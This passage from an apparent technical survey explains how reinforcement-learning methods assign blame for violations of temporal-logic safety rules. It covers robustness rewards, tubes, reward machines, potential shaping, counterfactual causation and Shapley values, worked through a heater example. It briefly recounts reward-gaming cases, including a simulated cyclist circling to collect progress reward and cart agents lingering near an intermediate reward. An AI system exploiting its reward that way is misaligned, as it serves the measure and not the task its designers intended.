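|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New measure | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Successful runs that used the new measure satisfied the formula 20 to 25 per cent sooner than those that used the exact minimum. Without guidance, though, the exact minimum was the most reliable. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the arithmetic-geometric mean did badly because it jumps at some points and rewards large improvements in one part of the task too much. On this one task, spreading the blame at best made learning faster, and it often led the robot to the wrong route.

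### Funnels and tubes

More recent methods avoid stored histories by turning the formula into a target that moves over time. In Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = \rho(s_t) + \gamma(t) - \rho_{\max}$$

where $\rho(s_t)$ is the robustness of the present state, $\rho_{\max}$ is its highest possible value and $\gamma(t)$ is an allowance that shrinks over time (not a discount factor). Early in the episode, the agent can be far from its goal and still receive a positive reward. By the deadline, it needs a positive robustness. The agent has to know the time but not its past states. The method covers only a fragment of STL.

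Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, published in September, extend the approach to all STL formulas. Before training, another program constructs a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, the reward is

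$$k\,\big(r(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t)\rVert\big)$$

with $k$ a positive constant. The agent earns most at the centre and pays a penalty outside.

This places blame step by step. A tube for the heater could be centred at 70 with a radius of 10. With $k = 1$, the rewards after a1 to a5 are 6, −3, −12, −5 and 2. The largest penalty falls on a3, so the hottest reading is no longer masked. But this tube forbids any reading above 80, while the rule allows two in a row. A looser tube could let the machine run hot for two readings out of three, but the designer would have to fix in advance which two. A tube replaces "at some point" with a schedule, so the agent is penalized for departing from the schedule even when it keeps the rule.

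The rewards also add up, so good steps can offset bad ones. Two readings at the centre of the heater's tube add 20, which more than offsets the −12.

Jagabathula and colleagues report three case studies. A wheeled robot learned to stay in one region between seconds 15 and 20 and reach another between seconds 33 and 35, while avoiding obstacles. Constructing its tube took about a minute, and training took about an hour. A cart learned to swing up a pole and balance it while moving between two positions, after about 15 minutes of training. A simulated spacecraft learned to pass through one of two regions on its way to a target. It stayed within its limit on control effort, which an earlier tube method without learning had exceeded.

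The cart briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12 and then recovered. Jagabathula and colleagues present the recovery as an advantage because some stricter methods fail completely once the system leaves its tube. They acknowledge that even a short excursion could cause a collision, and they offer no hard safety guarantee. Their comparison with other methods lists features such as input limits and the need for history but no success rates, so it doesn't show whether tubes produce fewer violations than other robustness rewards.

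### Finding the part of a trajectory that broke the formula

Engineers who test vehicles and satellites face a similar problem when a recording violates a requirement. They have to find the part of the recording that explains the failure, a task called trace diagnostics. It doesn't involve training an agent, but it offers an alternative to the derivative for locating blame.

Zhang and colleagues use a violation epoch, the set of moments whose values caused the formula to fail. If an "always" fails, the epoch includes every moment when the condition failed, not just the worst one. If an "eventually" fails, the epoch includes the whole interval, since meeting the condition at any moment would have been enough. For the heater, the epoch contains the readings of 83, 92 and 85, while the derivative assigns blame only to the first.

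They apply this to monitoring while a system runs. In their example, a vehicle must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. It exceeds 10 at time 20, reaches its worst point at time 30 and is back under the limit at time 35. A second violation lasts from time 40 to 45. The standard upper bound falls to −5 at time 30 and stays there because it can never rise, so it reflects neither the recovery nor the second violation. An agent penalized for drops in this bound could commit the second violation without further penalty.

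Their causation monitor instead checks whether each new moment belongs to the violation epoch, and a second version measures how far the present value is from belonging to it. Both detect the second violation, and the second version also tracks the recovery. In their experiments, neither took much longer to run than existing monitors. But both evaluate each moment as it arrives. On the heater, they would flag only the reading of 85, because the rule had not yet been broken at 83 and 92.

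Collecting the moments that made each part of a formula fail can produce long explanations when the formula is complicated. In *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*, Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2022) look for known patterns of failure instead. With engineers from a satellite company, they compiled 34 causes of violations, each with a diagnosis that picks out the relevant records. For example, one requirement calls for a spike less than 0.5 seconds wide in the angle between the satellite's orbit and the Sun. If the signal has no spike because it rises steadily, the diagnosis gives the lowest and highest values of the rise.

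The satellite recordings averaged 438,224 records each, too many to inspect by hand. The tool finished within a minute for about 84 per cent of the combinations of recording and requirement, and it produced a diagnosis in 99.8 per cent of those. Boufaied and colleagues prove that a recording violates the requirement whenever one of their causes is present, but their list of causes is not complete. The percentages also measure only how often the tool gave an answer, and not whether the answer helped an engineer fix the fault.

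## How does a monitor that follows the rule step by step spread the cost?

A monitor is a finite automaton that tracks how close the rule is to being broken. Its state can change after every action, so a designer can assign part of the cost to each step that brings a violation closer.

### A monitor for the overheating rule

The heater's rule forbids three consecutive readings above 80, so its monitor needs four states. Three of them represent the current number of hot readings in a row (zero, one or two). The fourth, "broken", is absorbing, meaning the monitor never leaves it.

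| Monitor state | If the next reading is 80 or below | If the next reading is above 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | One |
| One | Zero | Two |
| Two | Zero | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken |

In the bad run, the monitor stays at zero after a1, moves to one after a2 and two after a3, and reaches the broken state after a4.

Quint and colleagues restore the Markov property by adding the monitor's state to the agent's observation. Normal heat at 85 can complete a violation or be harmless, depending on the previous reading. The monitor is in state two if the heat completes a violation and in state one if it is harmless, so a cost that also depends on the monitor's state can differ between the two cases.

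Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, prove that for any rule their monitors encode, an agent that observes only the present state of the environment and the monitor can do as well as one that remembers the whole trajectory. This can save a lot of memory. If the heater had 40 possible temperatures, the combined system would have 160 states, while storing the last three readings would take up to 64,000.

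The agent needs to see the monitor's state. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, point out that if a hidden monitor computes the reward, the same action in the same state can earn different amounts for no reason the agent can see. When they revealed the monitor's state to agents in an existing system, the agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively. Their version also added intermediate rewards, so the extra information may not explain all of the improvement.

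A monitor that outputs a number with each move is a reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the standard definition of a reward machine as a finite set of states, a starting state, a function that determines the next state, and a function that gives the reward for each move. The machine's input is a list of true-or-false statements about the environment, such as "the reading is above 80".

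The simplest machine for the heater outputs a cost of 1 on the move from two to broken and 0 on every other move. This is still terminal attribution at the violation point, so a4 receives the whole immediate cost.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it cannot count without limit. A budget of 25 speeding steps needs 27 states, which is manageable. But no finite machine can check that an agent has closed as many valves as it opened if there is no limit on the number of valves. Donnelly and colleagues write such rules in a monitoring language with variables, but the monitor may then have infinitely many states.

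### Charging for danger and refunding it

Potential-based shaping moves part of the cost to earlier steps. The designer gives each monitor state $q$ a number $\Psi(q)$, called its potential. Here the potential is the part of the cost that the agent has already paid on reaching that state. The charge for each step is

$$\tilde c_t = c_t + \gamma\,\Psi(q_{t+1}) - \Psi(q_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the monitor's state before the action and $q_{t+1}$ its state afterwards. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, shaping adds a potential at one step and subtracts it again at the next, so that nothing remains in the total.

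Suppose the potentials for zero, one and two hot readings are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The broken state has a potential of 0, because by then the agent has paid the actual cost of 1. Without discounting, the bad run gives these charges:

| Action | Move of the monitor | Original cost | Change in potential | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: normal heat at 70 | Zero to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2: high heat at 74 | Zero to one | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
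| a3: high heat at 83 | One to two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a4: cool at 92 | Two to broken | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| a5: cool at 85 | Broken to broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent had cooled at 83 instead, the monitor would have returned from one to zero, and that action would have received a cost of −1/3. The run's total cost would then have been zero, as the rule requires.

The totals always match because the intermediate potentials cancel. Over an episode of $T$ steps,

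$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\tilde c_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,c_t + \gamma^T\,\Psi(q_T) - \Psi(q_0)$$

If the first and last potentials are zero, the charges add up to the original cost on every trajectory. This property, called return equivalence, also holds with discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the charges for a2, a3 and a4 become 0.30, 0.27 and 0.33. Their discounted total is 0.729, which equals the discounted original cost, whereas redistribution by a perfect predictor raised it. A policy that always cools in time still has a cost of exactly zero.

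Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a partial converse, that no other way of adding rewards to transitions guarantees this in every environment. Other forms can be safe, but only with further assumptions about the environment or the reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the converse and its conditions.

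### Leftover potentials and missing refunds

The guarantee fails if the last potential is not zero. Suppose an episode ends right after a2, with the machine at 83. The agent has not broken the rule, but it has accumulated a cost of 1/3 that no later step can cancel. A policy that ended every episode this way would have an expected cost of 1/3 and exceed a budget of 0.05, even though it never broke the rule.

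*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) traces the problem to the term $\gamma^T\Psi(q_T)$, which depends on where the episode ends and so can make one policy look better than another. The standard remedy, from Grześ (2017), is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, whatever state the monitor is in. If a2 is the last action, it is then assigned zero cost. The 2023 paper keeps non-zero final potentials because they can speed up learning more, and uses a separate procedure to recover the optimal policy.

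The right potential for the broken state also depends on when the cost arrives. If the cost of 1 arrives only when the episode ends, a potential of 0 straight after a4 would give that action a charge of −2/3, which would reward completing the violation. Keeping the potential at 1 until the cost arrives brings the charge for a4 back to 1/3, and the charge for the final step is then 1 − 1 = 0.

A more common mistake is to add cost for a warning without subtracting it when the machine cools. Suppose each increase in the count of hot readings adds 1/3. An agent that lets the machine reach 83 three times in one episode, and cools it each time, accumulates a total cost of 1, the same as for a violation, although the rule allows all three readings. The agent then has a reason to avoid high heat at 74 even when the task calls for it. Training code that clips negative costs to zero has the same effect,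 because it removes the subtractions.

Refunds without charges are worse. If the agent received 1/3 for every recovery and no penalty for the danger before it, it could keep gaining by overheating the machine and cooling it over and over. Reinforcement learning has well-known examples of this problem. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 case in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress towards a goal, learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly without arriving. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. With potentials, such loops bring no net gain because the agent loses on one part of the loop what it gains on another.

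The designer may also want to change the potentials during training, for example after discovering that a single hot reading is more dangerous than 1/3 suggests. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. Many algorithms, however, store past steps and train on them again later. If the designer raises the potential of state one to 0.6 and the code updates only the potential of the state entered in each stored step, entering state one adds a penalty of 0.6 but leaving it removes only 1/3, so about 0.27 remains in the total. Recomputing both potentials avoids this error, but Bahrpeyma notes that the agent is then learning a series of slightly different problems.

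### Why cooling still gets a third of the blame

The shaped costs still assign 1/3 to a4, even though it is the best action available at 92 degrees. The monitor encodes the rule but not how the machine responds to its heater. It is in state two whether the second hot reading is 92, when a violation is certain, or 85, when cooling to 78 would prevent one.

Potentials that also depend on the temperature can correct this. If the designer sets the potential at each point in the run to the chance of a violation, the charges equal the blame that an accurate critic assigned under terminal attribution, including zero for a4. However, the designer would have to know the critic's estimates before training.

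These potentials also start at 0.10 instead of zero, which lowers every episode's total cost by 0.10. Such a constant makes no difference in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in a CMDP the designer has to lower the budget by the same amount. Otherwise the policy in this example, which breaks the rule in one episode out of ten, would have an expected cost of zero and appear to satisfy a budget of 0.05.

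The link between potentials and critics is exact in simple cases. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora about Q-learning, a standard algorithm, when it stores a separate value for each state and action. Shaping affects learning in the same way as starting the unshaped algorithm with the potentials as its initial values, as long as the agent picks actions using only the differences between their values. For the heater, the potentials amount to a first guess that the cost still to come is 0, 1/3 or 2/3 after zero, one or two hot readings.

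Training then corrects the guess. At 92, an accurate critic of the shaped costs predicts a further cost of 1/3. When a4 incurs exactly that cost, it gets no blame. The critic therefore determines the final division of blame, and the division made by shaping matters mainly while the critic is still inaccurate. Good potentials shorten that period, and bad ones can lengthen it.

Both effects appear in Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*. They tested an earlier kind of potential, which counts how many moves of the monitor remain before the task is complete. In one task, an agent on a small grid had to reach a region before a deadline. The monitor had a state for each step that passed, but each of those states was one move from success. The potential therefore never changed while the agent was on its way, and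 the shaped agent learned no faster than one rewarded only at the end.

In another task, the agent could visit either regions A, B and D or regions C and D. The second route needed fewer monitor moves, so the potential favoured it, but obstacles made it much longer to walk. The agent with the single final reward did far better than the one with the misleading potential.

Balakrishnan and colleagues' own potential adds the physical distance to the next region and an estimate of the distance from there to the goal. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells with three regions to visit in order, agents trained with either of the other two rewards learned nothing useful in 50,000 rounds, while agents trained with the new potential began to succeed relatively quickly. They also learned a reliable policy fastest in the deadline task. A robustness-based method that stores recent states, like Jones and colleagues',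 came second in that task but gave unstable results. It couldn't be run on the larger tasks because storing the history took too much memory.

They also state that their shaping cannot change the best policy, but it can when episodes stop at a time limit, as theirs do. The potential at the end of a failed episode is its remaining distance from the goal, and this is left over as a penalty. Suppose success is worth 10 and each unit of remaining distance subtracts 1. One policy succeeds half the time and otherwise ends 10 units away, so it scores 5 − 5 = 0. Another succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise ends 1 unit away, so it scores 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. The agent would prefer the second policy, although it fails more often. The problem disappears when some policy always succeeds, as was nearly the case in these experiments.

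### A penalty for the rest of the episode

Shaping penalizes the agent once for a violation. Adalat and Belardinelli use a harsher rule, in which monitors give a reward at every step for a set of formulas, each with its own weight. A Boolean monitor rewards the agent only when a formula is satisfied. A quantitative monitor scores the formula between 0 and 1, combining its parts with minimums and maximums as the robustness degree does. It stores the running values in registers. For example, the register for "always balanced" holds the lowest balance score so far. The number of monitor states grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

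Once the trajectory breaks a safety formula, the monitor outputs a fixed number $\zeta \le 0$ at every remaining step, in place of the rewards from all the other formulas. Adalat and Belardinelli aim to prevent an agent from returning to a positive total after an unsafe act, such as driving through a red light.

The total penalty depends on when the violation happens. With $\zeta = -1$, no discounting and an episode of 100 steps, a violation at step 4 leads to a total penalty of 97, and one at step 95 leads to a penalty of 6. As in terminal attribution, none of the penalty falls on steps before the violation.

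The agent also has no incentive to limit the damage. After a4, the heater's agent receives $\zeta$ whether it cools the machine to 78 or heats it to 94 and beyond. Every continuation of the same length has the same value, so training cannot favour cooling. The agent's behaviour then depends on its initial policy and on what it has learned in other situations. If $\zeta$ is negative and some action ends the episode, the agent's best choice is to take that action, even if doing so wrecks the machine.

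A single cost of 1 followed by an absorbing state has a related flaw. Later readings add no cost, but the agent can still earn task rewards, so it may run the machine at whatever temperature earns the most reward. The fixed penalty removes that incentive and leaves the agent indifferent.

To encourage recovery, the monitor has to keep distinguishing better from worse behaviour after the violation. For the heater, it could add a cost of 1 for every further consecutive reading above 80. High heat at 85 would then cost 1, and cooling would cost nothing. However, the expected cost would no longer equal the probability of a violation, so the designer would have to choose the budget again. Adalat and Belardinelli did not measure what their agents did after a violation.

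They compared their monitors with hand-written rewards on twelve tasks, three of which come from a set of small grid worlds designed to test safety. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. In Conveyor Belt, it has to push a vase off a moving belt before the vase falls and breaks. In Sokoban, it has to move a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. The table shows average task completion in per cent.

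| Task | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The monitors did slightly better on Sokoban and much worse on the other two. The hand-written reward beat the quantitative monitor on nine of the twelve tasks. These figures are averages over all training episodes, so slow learning and a poor final policy both lower them.

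Quantitative scores helped most where the agent's distance from success was easy to measure. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum up to a given height, task completion was 95 per cent with the quantitative monitor and 5 per cent with the Boolean one. On the small grids, Adalat and Belardinelli found that distances could draw the agent towards obstacles, so they often used true-or-false conditions for both monitors. They also restricted the monitors to what the agent can observe, a limit that did not always apply to the hand-written rewards.

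Of the three grid worlds, Conveyor Belt comes closest to a slow violation. The agent has only four or five steps to save the vase, and if it wastes them, nothing it does later can help. The safety formula, "the vase is never broken", remains satisfied throughout those steps, so the monitor gives no warning until the vase breaks. One would expect the low scores from a monitor that doesn't encode the dynamics, although the experiment did not isolate that cause. In the other two grid worlds, a single position is enough to break the rule. The results are therefore better evidence about monitors as a source of rewards than about how they divide blame over many steps.

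### Timers instead of counters

The heater's monitor can count readings because they arrive at regular intervals and the rule concerns a single streak. Rules in signal temporal logic can have several deadlines running at once, and observations can arrive at irregular intervals. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) handles such rules with a list of timers.

The heater's rule can also set a deadline. After any reading above 80, one of the next two must be 80 or below. In Bozkurt and colleagues' method, the machine begins with a weight of 1 in a watching state. Each hot reading starts a new timer, which takes half of the weight still in the watching state. The timer's weight moves to a "kept" state if a cool reading arrives in time, and otherwise to a "failed" state, where it stays. The reward at each step is proportional to the total weight in the watching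 and kept states.

| After | Watching | On timers | Kept | Failed | Weight that earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: 74 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a2: 83 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a3: 92 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| a4: 85 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| a5: 78 | 1/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The reading of 78 comes in time for the timers that started at 92 and 85, but too late for the one that started at 83, so half of the weight is permanently lost. The reward falls most at a2 and least at a4, so the correct action gets less of the immediate blame than with potentials of 1/3 and 2/3. The repeated halving causes this difference, and the machine has no more information about the heater than the simple monitor.

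If the agent cools at 83, the reward drops by half for one step and then returns to its full value. The machine never makes up for the lost reward, so a hot reading that the rule allows still slightly reduces the agent's total reward. After a violation, the agent can still lose the weight that remains in the watching state. Unlike an agent with a fixed penalty, it therefore keeps some incentive to avoid a second violation. That incentive weakens with every hot reading.

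The full method also treats a reading near the limit as partly above and partly below it, and divides the weight accordingly. This rewards the agent for keeping some distance from the limit.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the rule with certainty. That return requires the full reward at every step, which is impossible when the agent must first reach a target, as in all of their experiments. The proof does not establish whether the best policy in such a task satisfies the rule.

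### Monitors against robustness rewards

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a cart with a pole and on four simulated robot arms and hands. A partial version of the task required the agent to visit a region on the right and then one on the left while staying within a safe interval. The full version also required the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps of being in either region.

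The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm, and their reward at each step was the robustness of the trajectory so far. They came in four versions with different kinds of memory; three received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and the fourth used a recurrent network. Each method had 400,000 training steps and five runs, and each test consisted of 100 episodes.

On the partial task, agents trained with reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100 per cent. They beat agents trained with robustness rewards in four of the five environments, and the robustness agents were competitive in the fifth, a robot arm called Fetch. On the full task, the robustness agents' satisfaction rates dropped substantially, while the reward machine agents' rates were at or near the maximum. Softening the boundary made little difference to how often agents satisfied the rule, but it usually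 gave them a wider margin.

This is the most direct evidence that an automaton can be a better source of rewards than a robustness score when a rule has deadlines. However, the reward-machine agents also had a more compact memory, so the result does not show whether the reward or the memory caused the improvement. Testing an agent that observes the timers but receives robustness as its reward would separate the two effects. The list of timers is also limited to 50 entries, and the machine treats any that do not fit as failures. Bozkurt and colleagues name this as the main limitation for rules that create many deadlines at once.

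Gómez Ruiz and colleagues combined the two approaches in April 2026. They kept the reward machine small and used temporal-logic formulas to trigger its transitions. The score of a formula that spans a whole episode means little until the episode is nearly over, so in their driving task they used formulas spanning about ten steps as triggers and kept the longer ones for evaluating the trained agent.

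The cart-pole task used by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues shows how a machine's rewards can trap an agent. The cart had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after visiting A and 10 per step in B. Some agents stopped near A and collected 2 per step for the rest of the episode. The researchers added a formula for being stuck, which ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side of the track for 300 consecutive steps. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some runs without the formula stayed around 800. Ending the episode worked as a penalty here because every step had a positive reward.

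In a second task, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, the agent with the reward machine scored 0.98 on average, compared with 0.20 for an agent with only the original reward. The comparison favored the reward machine because the other agent had no intermediate reward for the key. The results were also noisy, with five runs per grid. The agent with only the original reward scored 0.18 on the smallest grid and 0.97 on the next size up.

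The third task, highway driving, included a rule like the heater's. A formula called "too close for too long" became true when the car had been dangerously near another vehicle for ten steps, and the machine used it as a trigger. Driving improved during training under every penalty setting Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tried, but they did not compare the machine with a robustness reward or with a penalty for each step spent too close.

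## Which action would have had to be different?

A monitor applies the rule as written, so it can penalize even the correct decision to cool at 92 degrees. Counterfactual methods assign blame to an action only if changing it would have changed the outcome.

Lawyers use a simple version of this idea, the but-for test. An act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The table applies the test to the overheating machine by changing one action at a time and keeping the later actions as they were.

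| Change | Readings after a1 to a5 | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74, 83, 92, 85, 78 | Yes |
| a1: cool instead of normal heat | 63, 72, 81, 74, 67 | No |
| a2: normal heat instead of high | 74, 78, 87, 80, 73 | No |
| a3: cool instead of high heat | 74, 83, 76, 69, 62 | No |
| a4: normal heat instead of cooling | 74, 83, 92, 96, 89 | Yes |
| a5: normal heat instead of cooling | 74, 83, 92, 85, 89 | Yes |

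Changing a2 or a3 prevents the violation, but no change to a4 does. The earliest cause is therefore a2, and the last chance to prevent the violation is a3. Both pass the test, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The row for a1 shows that the result also depends on which alternatives count. Cooling at 70 would have prevented the violation, but only because every later reading would have been 11 degrees lower. Few people would call normal heat at 70 a mistake, and the policy always chooses it there. If the alternatives are limited to actions the policy sometimes takes, a1 is no longer on the list and a2 becomes the earliest cause.

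### Too much blame, or none

The heater run is a case of joint causation, because the violation required high heat at both 74 and 83. If an action's blame is the difference it made, a2 and a3 each get the full cost of 1, so the blame adds up to 2 for a violation with a cost of 1.

Overdetermination has the opposite effect. Suppose one episode covers two shifts, each starting with the machine at 70, and the agent repeats the same bad run in the second shift. The penalty is still 1 per episode. Correcting an action in one shift leaves the violation in the other, so no single correction changes the penalty and the total blame is zero.

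*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) retells a well-known puzzle of this kind. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The paper suggests a more serious version in which Suzy is a car's autopilot, Billy is the driver supervising it, and the bottle is a pedestrian.

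Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality uses a wider test for such cases. A set of actions caused an outcome if changing those actions, while certain other facts stayed as they actually were, would have prevented it, and changing only part of the set would not have been enough. Suzy's throw passes this test because Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break. In the two-shift episode, each cause is a pair of actions, one choice of high heat from each shift.

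Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility. An action's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of changes that includes the action and prevents the outcome. In the original heater run, a2 and a3 each have a degree of 1. In the two-shift episode, each of the four choices of high heat has a degree of 1/2. The degrees add up to 2 in both cases, so a designer who used them as per-step penalties would double the penalty for a violation.

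### Agents that would have tried again

These definitions work poorly when later actions depend on earlier ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second. Removing the first act would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would then have poisoned the water at the second chance. Under the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore a pair of decisions, to poison the water and later not to poison it.

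Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that a decision can be part of a cause only if the agent would have made it with the same information in the altered run. The assassin's second decision fails this condition because the water would not have been poisoned. It becomes a background circumstance, leaving only the first decision as a cause.

The assassin's degree of responsibility has a similar problem. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives 1/2, because saving the victim takes two changes. An assassin who would have given up after one attempt gets 1, so the more persistent assassin gets less blame for the same act. The 2022 paper corrects this by not counting the agent's own background decisions, which gives both assassins 1.

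Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, to see how often the definitions disagree. In one five-card game that ended 0–0, they found 19 combinations of cause, correction and circumstances that would have let the agents win, considering changes to at most four actions. In games with 12 decisions, judged by their definition, the but-for test wrongly counted at least three decisions as causes in most runs, and the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly counted at least two. Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of at most 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the formula.

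These figures measure disagreement between definitions. They don't show which definition would help an agent learn, which the study did not set out to test. But the 19 combinations are a reason not to treat "the cause" of a long failure as a single fact.

### Dividing the cost exactly

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among contributors so that the shares always add up. Imagine correcting the actions of a bad run one at a time, in random order. Each action's share is the average reduction in cost at the moment of its correction. For $n$ actions, the share of action $i$ is

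$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other actions and $v(S)$ is the cost avoided by correcting the actions in $S$.

In the heater run, changing whichever of a2 and a3 comes first in the order prevents the violation, and changing the other then has no further effect. Each comes first half the time, so each gets 1/2, and a4 gets 0. In the two-shift episode, each of the four choices of high heat gets 1/4. In both cases the shares add up to 1, the actual cost.

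An exact calculation needs the outcome for every combination of corrections. Twenty actions have more than a million combinations, so long trajectories require random sampling. The shares also don't reflect the agent's habits. High heat at 74 would still get a share of 1/2 even if the agent almost always cooled at the next step and this run was a rare exception.

### Blame among several agents

Similar problems arise in dividing blame among the members of a team that fails. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) measures the failure as the gap between the team's expected reward and the best it could have achieved. This method assigns blame for how policies perform on average over many runs, not for a single violation.

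Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of assigning blame has all four properties that they think a fair method should have. The blame should add up to the whole gap. Agents who contribute equally should get equal blame, and agents who make no difference should get none. Switching to a policy under which the team does at least as well should never increase an agent's blame.

The Shapley value has the first three but not the fourth. Suppose two robots each choose between plans A and B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The second robot always chooses B. If the first chooses A, the team earns 0, and the first robot's share of the blame is 0.5 because the second could have improved the result far more by switching. If the first robot chooses B, the team earns 1, but neither robot can improve the result alone. They split the blame for the remaining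 gap of 9 equally, so the first robot's share rises to 4.5 even though the result improved. Training with these shares as penalties would push the first robot back towards the worse result.

The table compares four of the methods in the study.

| Method | An agent's blame | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | What the team would gain if only this agent changed | Can exceed the whole gap, or be zero when agents must change together |
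| Shapley value | Average gain from adding this agent's correction to those of others | Can rise when the agent improves the result |
| Banzhaf index | The same, but with equal weight for every group of other agents | Can exceed the whole gap, and can rise after an improvement |
| Average participation | A share of what each group containing the agent could gain, averaged over groups | Usually leaves part of the gap unassigned |

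Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. The total blame it assigns never exceeds the gap, and it satisfies a weaker form of the fourth property.

In one simulation, four agents all took an upper path when the task required some of them to take a lower one. When one agent on the lower path was enough, marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the gap, as the but-for test does with joint causes. When the task needed two, marginal contribution assigned no blame, as in the two-shift episode.

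Blame is also harder to assign when the agents' policies are uncertain. Shapley values calculated from estimated policies typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed cautious versions that never assign an agent more blame than full knowledge of the policies would justify. These versions assign less blame overall as the uncertainty grows.

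A designer who treated each step of a trajectory as a separate agent that acts once would face similar choices. But the impossibility proof covers teams in general, and does not show that the same conflict arises for every single-agent task.

### The advantage as an average counterfactual

Reinforcement learning usually avoids these disputes by comparing averages. In this run, a different choice at step 74 would certainly have prevented the violation. But the advantage of a2 is only 0.50, because it averages over everything the agent might have done afterwards.

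*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) distinguishes between asking what would happen and asking what would have happened. The first question can be answered with an average, which requires only repeated experience of the same situation, while the second depends on the particulars of one run.

The average depends on the policy's other choices at the same step and on its later choices. If the agent chose high heat at 74 every time, the average chance of a violation there would be 0.6 and the advantage of high heat would be zero. Like the persistent assassin, the agent would get less blame because it would have done the same thing anyway. So a training method has to make the agent try alternatives before it can learn from them.

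### Working backwards from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) calculates an action's advantage by working backward from the outcome to the probability that the agent took that action. If knowing the outcome makes the action seem more likely than usual, the action probably helped bring that outcome about.

Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the policy's ordinary probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $h(a\mid s,z)$ be the probability of the same action once the total cost from $s$ onward is known to be $z$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

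$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,z)} = \frac{P(z\mid s)}{P(z\mid s,a)}$$

The expected cost from state $s$ is the sum of $z\,P(z\mid s)$ over all possible costs. Multiplying and dividing each term by $P(z\mid s,a)$ turns this into an average over runs that begin with action $a$:

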